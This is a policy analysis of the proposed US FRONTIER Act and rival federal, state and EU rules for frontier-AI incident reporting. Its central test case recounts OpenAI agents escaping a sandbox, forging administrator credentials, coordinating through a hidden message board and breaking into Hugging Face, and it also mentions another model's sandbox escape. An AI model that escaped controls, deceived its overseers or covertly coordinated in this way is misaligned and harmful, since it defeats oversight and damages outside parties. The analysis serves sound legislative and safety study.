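It's unclear which version of the audit report the under secretary would get. One provision requires the developer to send a redacted copy, and another gives the under secretary access to a redacted version on request. But the bill's general rule on redactions requires a developer who redacts a publication to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. That rule seems to apply, since the developer must publish the audit report, though its lawyers could argue that specific provisions usually override general ones. The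 difference matters because the auditor's account of what went wrong is the part a developer would most like to redact. The bill plainly gives the under secretary unredacted reports of IVO assessments, and one added sentence could require the same for audit reports.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but doesn't list its models, so registration would show the government which companies to watch but not what they had built. The fees cover only the cost of registration, and the bill provides no budget for staff to read everything else developers submit.

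Officials would therefore have to rely mainly on the quarterly summary to learn about unreleased models. It is the part of the bill that best fits the problem Kwon and Casper described, since officials would receive it without having to know which model to ask about. But the company writes it, and the bill requires only "a summary of an assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes a broader duty for large developers to report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use. The bill's text directs the under secretary to set up a channel for such reports, but the quarterly summary is the only one developers must submit.

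A summary can also hide a weak assessment. METR could criticize Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey because it had seen Anthropic's reasoning, and an official with two pages of conclusions could not. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that a law requiring companies to share their assessments, but setting no minimum standard for them, gives companies a reason to do the work less rigorously or skip it. The under secretary could reduce this problem by including a standard for internal-use assessments in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

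### What counts as a critical safety incident

The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behavior.

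The 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer must report the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The under secretary may require more information by regulation, and developers can amend their reports.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" this faster rule. The sponsors probably meant to require both reports, but a company could read the exception to mean that telling law enforcement replaces the report to Commerce. The under secretary might then receive no official report of the most urgent cases.

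Members of the public could report incidents confidentially through the same channel. Nothing in the bill excludes employees, but they would get little protection because the bill does not ban retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no avenue to report a violation. That seems right, because the channel accepts reports of critical safety incidents, and a company could mislead its auditor or ignore its framework without having such an incident.

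### After a report arrives

The under secretary must review every report a developer files but may ignore reports from the public. The bill sets no deadline for the review and requires no reply. It gives the under secretary no general power to demand documents or interview staff after an incident, although he or she may order a new IVO assessment of a very large developer. A separate section lets the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model.

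Access within the government would be limited to people with "a specific need to know". State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and quarterly summaries under regulations that the under secretary "may" write but is not required to. An under secretary who didn't want to share could perhaps delay the states by not writing the regulations.

Congress would get much less information. Starting January 1, 2028, the under secretary would have to send Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents reviewed. The report would not include the quarterly summaries. Because there are so few frontier companies, officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company it involved, so they would be safest writing a vague report.

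The bill exempts IVO materials from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, but it does not exempt incident reports or quarterly summaries. Existing exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably protect much of their content. California's law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records act. Companies write more candidly when they know who will read their reports, so the lack of a federal exemption could make the reports less candid.

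A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for at least five years. The rule for IVO reports is stricter than the rule for frameworks, audits and transparency reports, because it allows redactions only as far as reasonably necessary and lets officials dispute them.

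Violating the reporting duties could bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. Developing or operating a model without registration would bring a fine of $10,000 a day. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who has opted in, though a federal suit over the same violation would put the state's suit on hold. The fines are modest for the biggest companies. A developer that only just qualifies as very large spends about $9 million a day on AI, so a court order to comply may worry it more than the fine.

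The bill bans knowingly false statements in transparency reports. It has no such ban for incident reports or quarterly summaries, though the general federal law against lying to the government would still apply.

### A test case from July 2026

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

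OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's fullest summary of the incident. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards and had tried to keep them off the internet. Agents running mainly on an internal research model, which OpenAI had never meant to release, exploited flaws in the company's systems to get online. They left messages for one another in a software storage service and shared what they found. Then they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 agents found this message board and 700 joined the attack.

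OpenAI is almost certainly a very large frontier developer, and the models involved were probably trained with more than 10^26 operations. Whether it would have had to report depends on the four definitions.

Nobody reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the incident was not a catastrophic risk that materialized. OpenAI's summary doesn't describe any theft of model weights. But the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an official would want to know whether they could have reached model weights from there.

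It is less clear whether the incident would count as deception. Arnold and Llerena examined it under state laws that use nearly the same wording, and found each element open to argument. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every available means to solve the task. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so it was arguably not designed to bring out an escape. They thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest element to show, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries. OpenAI's August account, published after their July analysis, strengthens the case somewhat, because it reports that agents forged administrator credentials and calls the whole incident a "warning shot". But the forged credentials fooled a computer system, and a court might not see that as deceiving the developer.

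That leaves loss of control, which the bill doesn't define. The agents acted for days on other companies' systems, against the limits OpenAI had set, before OpenAI noticed. Most people would call that a loss of control. But a less forthcoming company could argue that control is lost only when the developer can't stop the model, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on the day its security alert went off. The definition of a control incident in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would fit the case better, but the under secretary may not have the power to adopt it. Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and none of the listed rulemakings covers how to define "loss of control".

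The better reading is that OpenAI would have had to report, but two other cases from 2026 show how much depends on those three words. In April, an Anthropic researcher told Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model succeeded, contacted the researcher and published details of what it had done. Unlike the deception category, the loss-of-control category does not exclude tests designed to bring out the behavior, so Anthropic might have had to report this test even though it partly went as planned.

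The other case involved Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers. OpenAI wrote that Irregular had told its models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. The name of a fictional target also happened to match a real web domain. The models had not broken out of anything, so if this counts as a loss of control, it came from human error before the test began. Reporting it to a government would still be useful, because other testers could make the same mistake.

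### When would the clock have started?

OpenAI's account gives at least four possible starting points for the 72 hours:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Around the start of June |
| July 5 | The security team opened an incident after an outage that agents had caused | July 8 |
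| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity and investigators uncovered the agents' actions | July 22 |
| July 20 | Investigators connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in | July 23 |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face and went public by July 21, so it would have met either of the last two deadlines. A report on either of the earlier dates, early June or July 8, would have reached the government before the attack. The agents began using Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and broke into its servers on July 11.

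It is unclear whether OpenAI had "learned" enough in May to trigger the reporting deadline, because the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. A team had seen two of the main warning signs by then, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. If a junior team's observation counts, companies have a strong reason to build good internal alarm systems, but they may also report every odd log entry. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company benefits when warnings reach those managers slowly. Under the stricter reading, in which the team's knowledge counts, OpenAI would have been about seven weeks late, with a maximum fine of roughly $50 million.

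An early report might not have prevented the attack. It would have contained only a date and a short explanation, and someone at Commerce would have had to recognize that agents leaving notes for each other was serious, which OpenAI's own responders had not. The bill also doesn't require a developer to warn the victim. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without OpenAI's help. If Hugging Face had used the federal channel, its report would have been treated as one from a member of the public, which the under secretary may leave unread. An official who read both companies' reports could have connected them before July 20.

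A first report is rarely complete. By the end of July, OpenAI had found more affected organizations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend a report "as necessary" but sets no date for a final version. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the problem. The later report would cover how hard the escape was, how the company detected it, whether there were earlier warnings, and what safeguards the company will use before it restarts the tests. None of these is on the bill's list, but the under secretary could add them by regulation.

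From a quarterly summary at the end of June, officials might have learned that the research model existed, but probably not that the message board did if the people assessing risk hadn't heard of it. The compliance audit could have addressed a question that outsiders raised within days. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, that the models may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development. An auditor with access to the records could check that, although the answer might come most of a year later.

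### What states would give up

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office says the provision targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

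The FRONTIER Act's incident reporting duty is stronger than those in the state laws it would displace. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four incident categories in those laws require actual harm. The Act drops that requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. According to Mission Local, a state emergency services official told a hearing on August 10 that California's SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the hack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that none of these events triggered the California law. The bill would also require reports within three days, compared with California's 15.

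The bill's provisions on internal models are less original. Cal OES already offers developers a confidential channel for reporting incidents and submitting periodic summaries of internal-use risks, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The timing is a problem because preemption would begin before the federal requirements do. Preemption has no separate start date, so it would take effect when the bill became law. The under secretary would have 180 days to open the incident channel, and frameworks, audits and registration would begin after a year. If the president signed the bill on January 1, states could lose their power to require incident reports that day, while the federal channel might not open until the end of June. ARI objects to this gap and to the lack of an expiration date for preemption. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports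 the bill, also wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The sponsors would give up little by agreeing, since companies already have to comply with the state laws.

The meaning of "new" is also uncertain. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it predates the federal law. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, but a court would start with the text.

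ARI also fears that preemption could reach state laws that protect patients and consumers. The wording gives this some support, because the section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" in general, while those on transparency and auditing are tied to catastrophic risk. A state law requiring the developer of a small medical model to report dangerous errors might therefore be preempted, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require that developer to report anything.

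### Support, objections and status

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the June draft, and several former skeptics welcomed the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of quotations from Lori Trahan's office, though he also sees flaws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI considers it meaningfully better than the draft but says that important issues remain. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes that it applies only to a handful of companies. These quotations are a poor guide to overall opinion because a sponsor's press office chose them, but many include reservations. TechNet, an association of technology executives, responded by calling for a federal framework to evaluate national security risks and described the June draft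 as a constructive starting point.

ARI's most basic objection is that the bill leaves release decisions to developers. A developer could release a dangerous model if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the government could step in only afterward or in an emergency. This is accurate, though an IVO would check the judgment of very large developers. It is also a deliberate choice. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance may be a reason to postpone substantive restrictions, and required approval before release would be one. The reporting duties would still give Congress evidence for deciding later whether to require approval, provided that Congress received more than the yearly anonymized report.

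Bullock thought that passing the bill would be "a pretty heavy lift". By early September, the US House had recorded no action on it since referring it to committees in July.

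## How would the other federal proposals collect information?

The FRONTIER Act depends mostly on what companies write about themselves. Other proposals would have the government test the models, collect reports of faults from anyone who finds one, or promise companies that no agency will use their information to regulate them. None of these proposals is law.

The oldest proposal is the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced that September. The others are from the US House of Representatives in June 2026. They are the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, and three bills: the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* and the *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

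| Proposal | What the government would get | Who would receive it | Compulsory? | Could officials use it to regulate the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Code, weights and training data on request, plus its own test results | Energy Department | Yes | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft | Incident reports within 15 days; audit reports | CAISI | Yes | Apparently yes, but not what companies volunteer |
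| Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Access to models for testing | CAISI | No | No |
| Flaw Reporting Act (H.R. 9333) | Descriptions of flaws | NIST, or a university it chooses | No | Yes |
| Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Incidents, dangerous capabilities and some near misses, within 7 days | Commerce secretary | Yes | No, with exceptions |

### Testing as a condition of release

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. A developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and, on request, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. Nobody could deploy a model without meeting these duties. The minimum penalty for a violation would be $1 million a day, which is the maximum for a reporting violation under the FRONTIER Act.

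A developer that took part and supplied what the department asked for could still release a model that did alarmingly badly on the tests. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and could recommend ways to contain them, but couldn't require the developer to adopt them. The bill sets no time limit for testing, and it's unclear whether a company could release a model while the tests were still running.

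The duty to take part starts earlier than the ban on release. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, and it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. A laboratory could therefore use a model internally without breaking the ban, but it would apparently still have to let the department test the model. This only partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described, because the bill has no registration requirement and officials can't request the weights of a model they don't know about.

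The department also wouldn't hear promptly about accidents. Biometric Update noted that the bill provides for yearly updates to Congress but no standing system for reporting incidents, which Daniel Ho had urged lawmakers to add to testing. Under the bill, the department might have tested OpenAI's research model in the spring of 2026 and then learned from the news in July that the model had broken into Hugging Face.

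Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Senate bill defines loss of control. The definition includes a model that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It also includes a model that behaves contrary to its instructions, which could describe a chatbot that writes 600 words when the user asked for 500. This breadth does little harm because the definition only guides what the testers look for, though it would be far too broad to trigger fines.

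A bigger worry is that someone could steal the model weights companies give the department and run the models without their makers' safeguards. The bill calls for classified testing, but it has no rules on how the department should store the weights or when it must delete them.

### What would companies have to report, and how fast?

The Great American AI Act draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, five times as long as the FRONTIER Act would. But it defined such incidents more broadly, covering any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as well as loss of control and unauthorized access to weights. OpenAI had tried and failed to keep its agents off the internet, so it would have struggled to argue that the July incident didn't count. However, a risk-mitigation measure also fails whenever a user persuades a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse,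 and developers can't usefully report every such case.

The draft would have let the commerce secretary write any necessary rules, so officials could have narrowed the phrase, though that might have taken a while. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different proposal, cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks that still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. The draft's whole reporting section would have expired after three years.

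The draft would have placed no duties on companies with $50 million or less in revenue in the previous year, because it did not count them as frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could therefore have lost control of a model without having to report it to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act removes the revenue test for incident reports. It also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, whereas the draft only told CAISI to open a channel for them.

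Industry critics objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Incident Reporting Act as a separate bill partly because he thought it could move faster and win bipartisan support. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* entry (2026) still listed no Democratic sponsor.

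Moran's bill has the most useful list of things to report, covering capabilities as well as events. A company would have a week to report that its model could materially help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. It would also have to report evidence that a model, unprompted, could greatly speed up AI research, if the company believed this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Developers often learn such things from internal tests, months before anything goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable deadline for reporting a worrying test result.

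The bill also covers some near misses. A company would have to report a serious incident that was likely to happen but didn't, if the only reason it didn't was something other than the company's own safeguards. For example, this would apply if a model gave a user real help with a weapon, but the user lacked the skill to build it. It wouldn't apply if the company's monitoring system had stopped the user. This exclusion leaves out much of what other developers could learn from, such as how close the monitoring came to failing. However, when the near miss involves an agent trying to escape, another part of the list would usually require a report of the attempt.

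In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's security team opened its incident on July 5. If the reporting clock had started then, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by July 8, three days before the break-in. Moran's bill would have required one by July 12, a day after the break-in, and the draft by July 20. Moran's bill also calls for faster reports of imminent or ongoing risks, but OpenAI's responders didn't realize on July 5 that they had one.

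### Voluntary tests and a database of flaws

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law, rename it again, and keep its testing voluntary. Companies could sign agreements for classified and unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security. CAISI's director would use capabilities to define which systems are covered, which avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold. But the director would have no power to make or enforce rules.

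The bill might help address the lack of public reports on American models, because it lets the director publish any evaluation. But another clause forbids publishing any information a company provides unless the company consents. A company could argue that this clause covers test results because the testers relied on access it gave them. The better reading is that the results are CAISI's own work, but CAISI has good reason not to dispute the company's claim, because it needs the company's agreement for the next test.

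The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would instead collect reports of flaws in AI systems. Its lead sponsor, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed a full replacement text within days of introducing it. That text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. For example, a researcher might find that hidden text on a web page can make an AI assistant email a user's files to a stranger. The researcher could report this to a national database, and other companies could check whether their own assistants have the same weakness.

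This approach suits products that outsiders can use. It would do much less for internal models, because nobody outside OpenAI could have found a flaw in a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Companies could report their own flaws, but Ross's text doesn't offer them secrecy or protection from lawsuits in return.

Under the bill, NIST would only bring people together to consider a voluntary process for reporting incidents and assess whether it would be worth the cost, with three years to report to Congress. An earlier version, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, easily cleared a House committee in September 2024 (CyberScoop, *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database*, 2024) but went no further. The new title replaces "incident" with "flaw", which describes the bill more accurately.

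### From voluntary standards to required audits

In February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, joined Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, in introducing the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026) described as a way to develop voluntary standards and conduct testing. In October she changed her approach and published a framework that would require developers to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves itself or builds other models without human instruction.

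The framework would go further than the FRONTIER Act by restricting releases as well as requiring reports. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), no company should release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards. The framework has no bill text yet. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties were undecided and could be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on his own AI bill without Cantwell.

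The annual defense bill often includes measures that would struggle to pass alone. In 2026, senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to it (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Such an exemption could make it legally safer for rival developers to share findings about dangerous models with each other, but it wouldn't by itself get those findings to the government. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on December 8 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has separate divisions for water projects and forests but none for AI, so any reporting provision would have to be a smaller part of another division.

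### Would a promise not to regulate make companies more candid?

The AI Security and Innovation Act forbids federal, state, local and tribal governments to use what a company gives CAISI to regulate the company's related activities. The reason is that a company free to refuse a test will probably do so if it expects the results to be used to regulate it. Even a company that has to report can write so little that nobody learns much.

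But the same promise could keep the best evidence from the officials who need it. Suppose all five companies with testing agreements told CAISI that their agents had forged credentials during tests. CAISI could publish voluntary guidance. If Congress later let an agency set security rules, that agency could not use the companies' reports in court to defend a rule requiring better protection of credentials. It would have to find the same facts elsewhere, and the companies hold most of them.

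Someone who supports the promise and also believes rules should wait for evidence is asking agencies to prove a marginal risk without the measurements most likely to show it. Congress could still act, because a new law can override an old one, but every response to a new finding would then need a new law.

For now the promise would restrict the government very little, since no federal agency has a general power to set safety rules for frontier models. It would restrict the government more if the FRONTIER Act also passed. If a voluntary test showed that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Department might want to issue an emergency order suspending it. That looks a lot like regulating the company's activity, and the AI Security and Innovation Act makes no exception for emergencies. The department could argue that the test result was its own information, but it would have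 to make that argument during the emergency.

Moran's bill handles this better. It keeps a company's report out of any civil or criminal case against that company, and it bars governments from using the information to regulate or take enforcement action against the company. Officials may still use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. They may also rely on the same facts if they learn them independently. Without that second exception, a company that expected an investigation might hand its records to the government and then claim that officials couldn't use them.

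The first exception may be too broad for the promise to mean much. Most safety rules exist to prevent a risk to public safety, so a government lawyer could cite the exception to get around the ban. Company lawyers will notice this too, so their clients may disclose less than Moran hopes.

His bill would at least get the evidence to Congress. The commerce secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or ongoing. Only two of the ten would come from the minority party. Still, Congress would receive far more than the yearly anonymized summary in the FRONTIER Act.

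The Great American AI Act draft contains nearly the same ban as the AI Security and Innovation Act, but seems to apply it only to information companies share with CAISI under the center's general duties. A different section covers mandatory incident reports. The drafting is untidy because those general duties also include receiving audit reports and referring violations to the attorney general, which would be pointless if nobody could act on them. The sponsors probably meant to protect only information that companies volunteer.

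Hawley and Blumenthal make no promise at all. Their bill is meant to inform regulation, and the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days that could include licensing. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would depend less on companies' candor, because testers who have the weights can run the model themselves instead of relying on a company's description. Testers would still benefit from the developer's help in getting the model to perform as well as it can, but a company that feared nationalization might not offer much.

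There is some evidence that companies will cooperate without legal protection. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first testing agreements in 2024, when no statute protected what they shared. But the center they dealt with couldn't punish them, so this doesn't show that they would be as open with a regulator.

A narrower promise might keep most of the benefit. Congress could keep a report out of cases against the company that filed it, while letting agencies use it in an emergency or as evidence for rules that apply to every developer. A company might still withhold information to avoid a general rule, but its rivals would have to follow the rule too, so it would lose less than from a fine or lawsuit aimed at it alone.

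### Employees as a source

A promise to the company doesn't help if its managers don't know about a problem or don't want to report it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and the internet, weeks before the company's leaders understood what was happening. Such employees may know more than any official report contains, but they could lose their jobs for sharing what they know.

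The Great American AI Act draft would have banned employers from firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting current and former employees and contractors for reporting what they reasonably believed was an AI violation. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and, if it hadn't decided within 180 days, go to federal court and request a jury trial. A worker who won would get the job back with double back pay. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to take these rights away or force the dispute into arbitration. The FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of the draft, has no such protection.

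The draft's protection was limited because it defined an AI violation as a breach of federal law related to AI, and there is little such law. An employee might see something dangerous that is legal. The draft also protected the kinds of disclosures listed in a statute for federal workers, which include disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. This may have been meant to fill the gap, but a court would have to decide how a rule for civil servants applies to a private laboratory.

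The draft protected employees' reports to government officials, law enforcement, members of Congress, and supervisors or others in the company with authority to deal with misconduct, but it did not list outside evaluators.

Suppose a company fires a safety researcher who told an outside evaluator that the company's tests missed a serious problem. The company says it fired the researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but the researcher says the criticism was the reason.

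Outsiders would find it hard to tell who was right. A company has good reasons to control information about its models, since a careless disclosure could help a thief or a competitor. But outside reviewers learn more when employees speak freely, and employees who see a colleague fired may become more guarded even if the firing was justified.

The draft probably wouldn't have protected this researcher for talking to the evaluator. Someone who took the same concerns to Congress or a federal agency would have had a stronger claim, but the company could still have won by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. A serious breach of security policy could meet that test. The draft borrowed its burdens of proof from a law that protects airline workers.

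The same gap would have affected the draft's own auditors. Companies would have had to give IVOs access to their staff, but an engineer who told an IVO about a hidden problem might not have been protected from retaliation. Congress could add licensed IVOs to the list of protected recipients, along with any evaluator the company had agreed to work with. Both would normally have confidentiality obligations already, so this would carry much less risk of leaks than protecting disclosures to anyone.

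## What have existing reporting systems produced?

The federal government has imposed one reporting requirement on AI developers. It lasted about a year, and the reports never became public. California and the European Union have since opened channels for reporting AI incidents, but neither has published how many reports it has received. Reporting systems for aviation and medical devices are decades older and have received millions of reports, so most of the evidence on what makes reports useful comes from them.

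### Biden's reporting order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training, or planning to train, very powerful AI models. The companies had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations, which California and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also chose later. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so at first the reporting requirement mostly covered companies' plans.

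Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach the model threshold in under twelve days at full speed. These reports gave officials a way to check what developers told them. A data center is harder to hide than a model, and an official who knew of a huge cluster with no reported training run could ask what it was for. The FRONTIER Act does not require owners to report their clusters.

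Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defense. One provision lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey defense suppliers. Anyone who willfully ignores a demand can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. Critics in Congress and industry thought Biden was stretching a wartime law to regulate a civilian technology. The department answered that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were safe and reliable. That argument seems fair for questions about stolen weights but weaker for a general review of safety testing.

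In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would report any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned within six months. The department would then send questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. The department estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report. The rule would have partly solved the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described, because officials would have heard about a model before it existed and could have asked about it specifically.

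President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalized the rule. The episode shows that a reporting duty with no statute of its own is easy to end. The department had collected some information before the revocation. The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, and the department later ran a pilot survey. But the Act treats such information as confidential, and neither administration published a summary or a count, so nobody outside the government can tell whether officials learned anything from the reports.

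### State channels

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. According to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

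There are no public figures on the reports received. Cal OES must send the legislature its first annual report on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. CalMatters (2025) explained that until then, state legislators and the governor may see the incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, but the public can't.

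The number may be small, because California's law mostly covers incidents that cause actual harm. It therefore missed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law also excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's, although that exclusion applies only to deceptive behavior by a model. Mission Local reported that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May 2026. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, and the law didn't cover it either.

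A lack of reports to Cal OES could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition was too narrow, or that companies were ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They hope California's experience will help the federal government, and they list how incident reports are sorted among the choices that will shape the system for years. By that standard, the first year has been disappointing. The most useful evidence came from voluntary disclosures and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave limited access. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only 18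 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

State officials seem to agree that too little gets reported under the law. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The announcement recommended expanded incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and limits on AI systems that design their successors. The legislature would have to act on most of these proposals.

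New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Both give developers 72 hours to report and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's $1 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). New York's reporting duty starts on January 1, 2027, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has published no count of reports. The faster deadlines may matter less than they appear to, because these laws define incidents much as California's does, and an event outside the definition has no deadline.

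### The European channel

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2, 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission got the power to enforce this requirement a year later.

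The Act leaves the number of days open. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model led to | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
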